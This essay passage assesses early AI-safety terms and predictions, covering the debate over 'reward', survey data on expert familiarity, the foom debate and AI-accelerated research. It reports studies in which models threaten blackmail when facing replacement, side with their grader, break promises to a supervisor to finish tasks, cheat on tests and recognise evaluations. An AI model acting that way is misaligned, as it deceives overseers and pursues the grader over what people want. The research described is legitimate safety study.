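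Researchers who compared recent studies of AI scheming with this work worried about a similar mistake. Suppose experimenters tell a language model that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. If the model threatens to expose the affair, it may be trying to preserve itself, or it may be continuing the story as such stories usually go. Experimenters could try to separate these explanations by keeping the threat of replacement, removing the hints that make blackmail the obvious next step in the story, and writing down beforehand which result would count against their view.

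## Did the specialised vocabulary help or mislead?

Early AI safety used many loaded words, some its own and some borrowed from machine learning or economics. A specialised word can save time for people who know it, shut out people who don't, or lead people to treat an open question as settled before anyone has argued about it. For example, a researcher who calls a model's threat "blackmail" has already partly chosen one explanation of it over another.

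The term "instrumental convergence" mostly saved time. It refers to the claim that machines with very different goals would tend to seek survival and resources, so people who know the term can argue about whether the claim is true without restating it.

"Coherent extrapolated volition" was more of a barrier, because nobody could guess the idea from the name, even though it takes only one sentence to explain. Yudkowsky gave this name in 2004 to the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had longer to think.

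"Reward" is the best example of a word that can lead people to assume a conclusion without arguing for it. It is a term from reinforcement learning, but it seems to describe what a trained AI wants. This is the most serious of the three effects because it can mislead people who know the word well, whereas a newcomer who doesn't understand a term knows that they don't.

### Naming a program after what you hope it does

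Mainstream AI had this problem long before AI safety existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that researchers named parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs would have. Calling a routine SORT does no harm, because everyone knows what sorting is and can check the result. But nobody knew how to make a program understand anything. Researchers who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND were assuming what they needed to show, and were most likely to mislead themselves.

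McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it performed some part of understanding. Another option was to name it after what it did, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. This name is ugly, but it makes obvious the programmer's theory that understanding consists of finding where paths in a network meet, so readers can decide whether they agree.

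Drew McDermott called misleading names for parts of AI programs "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) also applied the term to the names of AI tests. Newspapers had reported that computers were getting better than people at reading, but the programs had only beaten people on a test of a very limited kind of reading.

The AI safety community had its own version of this warning. Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of AI Design* criticised people who give suggestive names to nonsense and then think the nonsense means something. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) suspected that nearly every LessWrong reader interested in AI, himself included, had made the same mistake anyway. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's essay had prepared people to notice meaningless words, but that it is harder to notice when an argument switches between a word's everyday and technical meanings.

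### What a reward does

Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and a single number, *w*, sets its chance of turning right, *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>). At first *w* is 0, so the chance is 50%. The robot turns right, and its trainer gives it a reward of *r*. The training program then adds *r* × (1 − *p*) to *w*. This is the simplest form of a method published in 1992, on which many later methods are based.

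With a reward of 1, *w* rises to 0.5 and the robot's chance of turning right next time rises to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised the chance to 73%, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%.

So the reward determines how much a past action changes the robot. The robot doesn't have to know that the reward exists, and the reward's only lasting effect is a larger *w*. In ordinary English, however, a reward is something people want and work for. This makes it easy to go from "the training rewards turning right" to "the robot wants rewards", and then to expect a cleverer robot to seize the button that delivers them.

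Alex Turner argued against this inference in 2022. He had written his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and had once believed the inference himself. He imagined a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and checking whether the robot still seemed certain to want it.

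The robot's training fits several goals equally well. If the button was pressed every time rubbish went into the bin, the robot might have learned to want rubbish in bins or to want button presses. If the bin was the only red thing in the room, it might have learned to approach red things. Turner also pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their main aim.

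Turner was making a logical point and a forecast. The logical point, that a trained AI doesn't pursue reward merely by definition, seems right. The forecast was that AI systems trained with reinforcement learning would not mainly pursue reward, and he later withdrew part of his argument for it. He had reasoned that a system would not know about reward early in training, so it could hardly come to value it then. But a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, including some about machines that seek reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen an idea the model already has.

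Experiments in 2026 made the forecast look less reliable. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues reported that as reinforcement learning progressed, versions of an OpenAI model increasingly favoured what they believed their grader wanted. The logical point still holds, because the researchers had to run an experiment to find this out.

The vocabulary continued to cause confusion because, since 2016, "reward hacking" had meant both tampering with the reward itself and finding a loophole in the task, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. When language models began to exploit loopholes, some people thought this refuted Turner's forecast. Turner himself drafted a post admitting that he had been partly wrong before he remembered that his forecast had not been about loopholes.

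### Who was responsible for the confusion?

AI safety researchers did not invent the misleading use of "reward". A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act to maximise a numerical reward, and Turner found similar statements in other well-known works. A community that used only mainstream terms would have picked up the same error.

Early researchers also had better reasons than the word "reward" to expect that advanced AI systems would search for whatever earned the most reward. Some of the most impressive systems of the mid-2010s, such as the Go program AlphaGo, searched for the moves that a learned estimate rated most highly, which made the expectation natural. One of Turner's critics argued that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero does seek reward, since with enough time to search it will give up pieces or territory whenever that improves its chance of winning. Turner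 thought it might still be pursuing something that had only coincided with reward in the past.

A researcher who had been in the field since about 2016 said that people there knew how training worked. By this researcher's account, they studied perfect agents because these were easier to reason about, and then forgot that training a system to do something does not mean it will do it perfectly. If so, the mistake came partly from their method, and a better word would have helped only a little.

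### Was the case for AI risk a word game?

By 2024 Turner had a long list of suspect terms, including "agent", "utility", "optimisation pressure" and "power-seeking". He wrote that much of the case for AI accident risk came down to "a set of subtle word games". A few weeks later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he called the field "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas", and worried that people were already making proposals to politicians in Washington based on those ideas.

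Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed that many terms were suggestive and that this was bad, but he thought their suggestiveness was hardly any evidence that the main arguments depended on them. He and Turner discussed Ajeya Cotra's argument that an AI trained by reinforcement learning might eventually seize control. Greenblatt said the argument would be just as good if "reward" were replaced throughout with "whatever led to reinforcement". Turner thought that without the word "reward" there was much less reason to single out whatever led to reinforcement as the AI's goal, from all the goals it might learn.

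They didn't settle it, but by then they were arguing about how AI systems learn, which is what the dispute should have been about.

Greenblatt's substitution is a good test, and instrumental convergence passes it because the argument does not need words like "want". If a program reliably brings about some result in many situations, and switching it off would prevent that result, then the program will tend to act in ways that keep it running. But this does not establish whether ordinary training produces such programs, and anyone who starts by calling the program an "agent" may overlook that question. Turner's complaint is therefore too broad as a verdict on the whole case, but it does apply to this question, where the case needed more support than it usually got.

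Another commenter thought people should criticise bad arguments instead of words. This person used "expectation" to mean a weighted average, as mathematicians do, and did not want to explain every time that it had nothing to do with a machine's inner life. Turner replied that he had concluded people were confused only after talking to them and finding mistakes that matched their vocabulary. He estimated that he had wasted about 3,000 hours on such confusions himself. Nobody has counted how often other people made the same mistakes.

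The researcher who remembered the earlier years had mostly heard the terms from beginners. Student groups did much of the recruiting, so people who had just learned the arguments were explaining them to people who knew even less. A detailed argument passed on this way gets shorter each time, until little is left but the suggestive words. Specialised terms are useful shorthand between people who can both explain them, but they work badly when neither person can.

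Plainer language isn't always safer. Turner's list included "predictor", a word that some people use to argue that a language model only predicts what humans value and never acts on it. Someone who describes training as just adjusting numbers may conclude, equally wrongly, that it could never produce intelligent behaviour. "Cognition-updater" isn't neutral either, since it suggests Turner's own theory of what training does. Another reader objected that replacing short words with long technical phrases gives the impression that people know what they are talking about. This reader thought that nobody yet has a good account of what an agent is, and that a vague word at least leaves room for one.

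### Do sceptics lack the concepts?

If the vocabulary kept people out, many AI experts should be unfamiliar with it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field asked them how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

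| Term | Field it comes from | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people) | AI safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
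| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 43% |

Field mistakenly wrote in the summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed answers show that at least 37% had heard of it, and that 21% knew it well or fairly well. The table also shows that more than 40% barely knew two technical terms from their own subject, so it isn't surprising that most barely knew one from another subject.

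People who knew the safety terms were somewhat more worried. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 23 people knew the term that well, so the difference amounts to two or three of them. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

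Field suggested that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments, but worry may also lead people to learn the terms. The sample included about ten professional safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship where Field did the study. They were much more worried than the other groups and more familiar with the safety terms, so they alone could have produced part of the correlation between familiarity and worry.

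Two other results count against the idea that sceptics mainly lack the concepts. Of the experts, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many of them must have accepted the main idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. Field also gave each participant a short text chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. The warnings did not change opinions by more than chance could explain.

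Reading one short text is a weak test because people can't learn a theory in five minutes. A better test would teach the arguments properly to a randomly chosen group of experts and compare their views with the other experts' a few months later. The survey shows that the vocabulary had not spread far, but it gives little evidence about whether learning it would change anyone's mind.

### The dispute over "mechanistic"

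A private vocabulary can also hide work that others have already done. The best-documented case is the term "mechanistic interpretability", which is more recent than early AI safety. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found that researchers used the term in four ways. In the strictest sense it means tracing cause and effect inside a model, and in a looser sense it means looking inside a model at all. Some people use it for anything written by a particular group, many of whom came from AI safety, and others use it for any attempt to understand a model.

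The name made sense when Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020. He studied programs that recognise images. Most people trying to explain them highlighted the pixels that mattered most, and Olah wanted a name for something more ambitious. In 2021 he and his colleagues moved on to language models. The name no longer described a new method there, because other researchers had been looking inside language models since at least 2016 and had held their own workshop since 2018.

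According to the older group, the techniques that the newcomers reinvented included probing and activation patching. In probing, a researcher trains a small program to read some fact, such as a word's grammatical role, from the numbers inside a model. In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. A popular guide for newcomers credited patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide classified patching as mechanistic but did not classify the 2022 paper that way.

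Someone who searches only for the technique's new name will miss earlier warnings about it, as well as the work that deserves credit. Earlier researchers had found that a badly designed probe could make random numbers appear to contain more information than a trained model, and had worked out better designs. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, newer versions of the technique inherited many of the old weaknesses, and people were repeating the same debates.

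Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older group, and much of their evidence of friction comes from social media posts, so they can't say how much work the newcomers duplicated. They generously credit the newcomers with bringing money and public attention, and with discovering a pair of components that lets a model continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "B" after "ABABA", which excited both groups. The older researchers had confusing terms too, and had argued for years about whether an "explanation" must describe what the model really does or only needs to sound plausible. But they argued at the same conferences, whereas the two groups interested in language models mostly published in different places.

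### New ideas need names

Defenders of the vocabulary can reply that every new subject needs new words, and that outsiders have adopted several of these. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv University as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But adoption doesn't prove that a term is useful, since researchers may have other reasons to use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought many established researchers had started calling their work "mechanistic" because students and funders liked the word.

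A term looks more useful when people outside the original community can give it a definite meaning and use it to work something out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy did this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with "terminal goals", which people want for their own sake, and "instrumental goals", which they want as a means to something else. Two of the three worked at Stanford and the third at the training programme MATS. They argued that the rewards people design for AI systems often mix the two kinds of goal, and built a simple example to study the consequences. Readers who distrust the words "goal" and "misalignment" can check what they refer to in the example.

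## How did the early claims fare once real systems could be studied?

By December 2026 there was real evidence about at least four of the early community's claims. The evidence counts against the claim that a small project could leap ahead with little computing power, and supports the claim that AI would speed up AI research. It is mixed on the claims that it would be hard to give machines human values through training, and that trained machines would pursue whatever their trainers measured instead of what their trainers wanted.

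### Could a small project leap ahead?

In November 2008 Hanson asked readers of Overcoming Bias to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself. The company plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. His question started the exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

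Hanson's nearest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet these tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team's AI should be different.

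Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools lacked "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He argued that a better mouse did not improve Engelbart's brain, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would use the improvement at once.

They did agree on many of the conditions that would let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. Such a lead would be more likely if quality depended on a few crucial choices, and less likely if competitors could find out about each other's work and copy it.

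For a while, events looked a little like Yudkowsky's picture. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in deep learning. But GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power. That figure is from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that such deals were ordinary business.

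Competitors have also copied each other quickly, as Hanson expected. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method.

Yudkowsky has read some of the evidence differently. In 2017 he argued that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, supported his side of the debate, because a fairly simple design had surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge within days. Hanson replied that one board game shows little about general ability. Better algorithms have mattered. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. But many organisations contributed those improvements, and the leading companies used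 them to get more out of enormous amounts of hardware.

Hanson did not foresee modern AI either. He expected scanned and simulated human brains to transform the economy first, and he admired Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He was right that AI systems learned slowly partly because they knew so little. But companies solved that problem by training general-purpose programs on huge amounts of text, an approach closer to the general learning methods Yudkowsky believed in than to Cyc.

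A scenario that Yudkowsky sketched in 2013 also got the order of events wrong. In it, an AI first improves itself as far as its available hardware allows, then becomes clever enough to work out the shapes of proteins. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins without improving itself. A narrow program could therefore do something Yudkowsky had used as a sign of great general intelligence. This does not refute his theory, because he had offered the scenario as an illustration with many extra assumptions.

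The same scenario allowed the AI to buy or steal time on other people's computers. The enormous data centres of 2026 count against the idea of a team with little hardware, but they don't rule out a sudden leap. A program that found a much better algorithm would now have far more computers to run it on than it would have had in 2008.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion began with machines that design better machines. By 2026, AI systems had started to help design better ones. In a post that September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

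Claude had also become better at choosing the next step in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared its choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

The share of research work Claude does is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take 74% as long, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go much faster, Claude would also have to help people with the other 74%.

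In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited more computing power and organisational investment for its latest model beating the trend. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

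Both statements may be true. AI could have become much more useful within a few weeks, or it could have contributed a lot to recent gains while other sources of progress slowed. Companies also have reasons to describe the same facts differently, since a speed-up impresses investors but alarms regulators.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

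*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

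Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The company's own statements could also have been clearer. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

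AI was probably speeding up research at one leading company by late 2026, though the size of the effect was uncertain. This is a success for the early theory, but both sides of the 2008 debate could claim it. Hanson's account of economic growth also depended on tools that help improve one another, and the gradual speed-up that Yudkowsky attributed to him would begin in much the same way.

The two men disagreed about what would happen next. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to produce another at least as large, and its speed depends on how long each one takes. The reaction in Fermi's nuclear pile doubled only every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that were released late. Yudkowsky noted that it would have doubled every tenth of a second if the neutrons released immediately had been enough to sustain the same growth factor. An AI company also has delays,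 because it must train and test a better model before the model can help with research.

Lorica reported that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Separately, METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

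### Do machines understand what people want?

In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes but understands nothing. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the device to get her as far from the building as possible. The building explodes and throws her body far away. You can add conditions to the wish, but there will always be another disaster you forgot to exclude.

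In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, posted on LessWrong in October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look much easier. You could describe the explosion to GPT-4 and get the answer that this was not what you wanted. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he argued that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be very hard to obtain a procedure that could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person before anyone built a superintelligence. GPT-4 came close to being such a procedure, and its developers had not needed to solve any deep problem in philosophy.

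Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always worried about what an AI would want. Getting an idea into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, they argued, and GPT-4 had shown only the first. Their colleague Rob Bensinger had made the same distinction before GPT-4 appeared, in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

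The literal claim that human values are complex, meaning that no short program could specify them, has survived. Large language models are extremely long programs. GPT-3, for example, contained 175 billion learned numbers.

But Barnett was right about the emphasis of many early examples, in which things go wrong because the instruction leaves something out. People can now give an AI a short, vague instruction, and it will usually fill in the rest sensibly. If developers can make an AI want to do what people mean, they don't have to write down everything people care about. That removes a large part of the problem as many readers understood it, but not the part that MIRI says it always considered the hardest.

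Understanding a request does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number and let it see a note that seemed to describe a program rewarding even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4".

The argument about what MIRI had meant resulted from loose wording. "Specifying human values" can mean describing them or making a machine act on them, and people who read the same essays came away with different predictions. If the early community had written down what a system like GPT-4 would and would not be able to do, Barnett and MIRI could have checked those predictions.

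### Do trained systems pursue the measure instead of the aim?

The story about the even number comes from research on the fourth claim. Yudkowsky gave an early version of that claim in his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise happiness from people's faces and voices, then using this to make the machines care about human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence trained on pictures of smiles might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The pictures fit "happy people" and "things shaped like smiles" equally well, so the training would not determine which the machine pursued.

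The claim is hard to test because a model that wants to please its grader will behave exactly like one that wants to do its job, as long as the grader rewards a good job. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented articles, textbooks and news reports. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded one style of programming and that users, or OpenAI's leaders, preferred another. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies were then given the same tasks. If both followed the grader, they would program in opposite styles. The researchers used documents instead of stating in the instructions what the grader rewarded, because a capable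 model might detect the test and give the answer the testers seemed to want.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one training run. The run aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, or either group against an invented European law. So the training seemed to increase the model's tendency to side with its grader specifically, rather than its willingness to follow authorities in general.

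In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and the other had learned that it rewarded honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
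|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward. It broke its promise only 9% of the time when it expected a reward for honesty. Before reading any of the documents, it had broken its promise about as often as the copy that broke it 87% of the time.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three copies of another model, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy favoured. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one programming style, that model shifted towards the grader by an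 average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

This is good evidence that training can produce the kind of failure Yudkowsky described. However, the o3 versions had no safety training, unlike the model OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger in some tests than others. Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training might only teach such a model what graders reward in particular situations, without changing its underlying preference, but they did not show that this happens.

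A model that cares about its grader doesn't have to be the dangerous machine the early theory described. Højmark and colleagues' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding being changed. Those two models would behave very differently once nobody was grading them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A model that wants a high score on its current task has less reason to plan a takeover than one that wants lasting influence.

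Evidence is weaker for the models that companies actually use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affected everything they did. In part of the argument, it made the less confident claim that training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment of this general kind. The company also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

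METR staff examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, but made no redactions.

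Critics of the early theory can rightly point out that large numbers of people were using these models without a catastrophe, though, as its defenders can answer, METR did not credit this to good alignment. The evidence so far is that training sometimes makes a model pursue the measure even when it knows what its developers want. This fits a modest version of the early claim much better than the original picture of a galaxy full of smiley faces.

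### Did the community change its mind?

Many researchers moved from mathematical models of ideal agents to experiments on language models, such as Højmark and colleagues' study. In 2024, MIRI announced that it would put most of its effort into persuading people and governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best evidence of what MIRI's leaders had and had not revised. They describe modern AI as something companies grow through training rather than design piece by piece. In the book's main story, a company, not a few programmers in a basement, runs a new AI on 200,000 chips at once. But the conclusion is at least as bleak as anything Yudkowsky had published before 2016.

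Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine under the title *More Was Possible*. Collier took the risk from AI seriously but thought they had failed to update their case. The early theory held that people would get only one chance to make AI safe because an intelligence explosion might take a machine from harmless to unstoppable before anyone could react. Collier complained that the book still relied on there being only one chance but hardly defended the idea of an intelligence explosion.

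The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, was also disappointed by the book. He had hoped for a version of their view that took account of recent AI and of criticism of their older arguments. He thought the book relied on a sudden jump in AI's abilities without arguing for one, and treated any imperfection in an AI's goals as though it would lead to catastrophe. The book also compared training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced humans who use contraception. MacAskill objected to this comparison because AI developers, unlike evolution, can test a model throughout its training and change the training if they dislike the results.

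Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint about speed by saying that there must be a first time when an AI could defeat humanity, however slowly it gets there. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gave Collier a similar reply and said the book's argument did not need an intelligence explosion.

That reply is coherent, but it weakens the argument, because slow progress gives developers more chances to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that the last step would still be so different that everything developers had learned along the way would fail, and MacAskill and Collier thought they had not shown this.

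Keeping a conclusion after replacing one of the reasons for it is not suspicious in itself, because a conclusion can have several. But losing a reason should make people somewhat less confident unless they have found a new one. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of disaster at about 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he thought it almost certain. He could reasonably say that AI had arrived sooner than he expected and that companies were taking less care than he had hoped. Those are reasons to expect disaster if alignment is very hard, but they are not evidence that it is.

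### Does being right show that the reasoning was good?

Someone can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, such as by picking a winning horse because they like its name. A careful forecaster who says there is an 80% chance of rain should see a dry day one time in five, so a dry day does not make the forecast foolish.

A few results are therefore weak evidence of how well a community reasons. Suppose sound reasoning gets questions like these right 70% of the time, poor reasoning gets them right 50% of the time, and a community is initially equally likely to use either. If it gets three out of four right, the chance that its reasoning is sound rises to 62%, and if it gets two right, the chance falls to 41%. Even four correct answers would raise it only to 79%.

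The real case is even weaker, because two of these four claims have mixed results and all four came largely from the same few people. Choosing four other claims might also change the score. The forecasts that Garfinkel collected would make the community look worse, while its early insistence that AI could be dangerous would make it look better.

Yudkowsky expected machines to pursue the wrong thing because the same training can fit several goals. Højmark and colleagues had to invent a new method for exactly that reason, so on this point he seems to have been right for roughly the right reason.

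His case for a small team was much weaker. He had argued that the design of a mind might be fairly simple, because a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. But a newborn cannot do physics or write programs. A person needs years of experience as well as genes, and companies have had to supply the equivalent of that experience with huge amounts of data and computing power. Someone could have raised this objection in 2008 without knowing anything about language models.

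Hanson raised a similar objection on the blog where Yudkowsky was then publishing, telling Yudkowsky's readers that a few insights would not be enough. Insularity can hardly explain why some of them kept believing in the small team, because they had been given the opposing case. Deference to Yudkowsky might explain it, but nobody surveyed those readers at the time.

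## Which remedies were proposed, and is there evidence that they work?

Members of the community proposed remedies for most of these hazards but rarely checked whether the remedies worked. The best measurement comes from a project in which sceptics and worried specialists argued about AI for eight weeks and still disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

| Remedy | Hazard | Main cost | Evidence |
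|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whom you defer to | Deference, repetition | Longer answers, some embarrassment | Tried by some people, effect not measured |
| Forming your own view | Deference, repetition | Months or years, and stress | Tried, personal accounts only |
| Checking one claim in depth | Deference | A great deal of time | Tried, personal accounts only |
| Contests for critics | Insularity | Prize money | Tried, effect not measured |
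| Joint projects with sceptics | Insularity, untestable claims | 31 to 80 hours for a typical participant | Measured, views moved little |
| Academic peer review | Insularity, private vocabulary | Months of delay | Tried, measured only in other settings |
| More varied funding | Insularity, deference to donors | Less coordination | Partly tried, effect not measured |
| A code for alignment research | Untestable claims, insularity | Paperwork and outside checks | Proposed, with a small trial of its scoring |

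### Saying where a belief came from

The easiest remedy is for people to say where they got their beliefs. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke suggested that people without time to work out their own timelines should name whoever they rely on, and that anyone who asks for a date should also ask how the speaker arrived at it. In one of Clarke's model answers, the speaker has put their own numbers into Cotra's method after half an hour's thought, but doesn't know her report well enough to judge its assumptions. Another speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it the most. A third has no view and doesn't know whom to trust, which is also useful to hear because the listener then knows not to count it as another opinion.

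Suppose a friend called Maya tells you, "My median is 2035." She means that she sees a 50% chance of AI matching people at most work by then. You can't tell whether she spent a year on the question or heard the date at a party. She could say this instead:

> My median is 2035, halfway between 2040, which I took from Priya's report without checking, and 2030, which I would say if I ignored everyone else's dates. I get 2030 mainly from how fast the coding tools at my job have improved, and I have spent only an afternoon on it.

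If you have already read Priya's report, the only new evidence is what Maya saw at work. You can ask her which tools she means and decide whether they justify such an early date. If two more friends say 2040 and name the same report, you have no reason to change your estimate. If all three had given only a date, their answers would have sounded like three separate forecasts within five years of each other.

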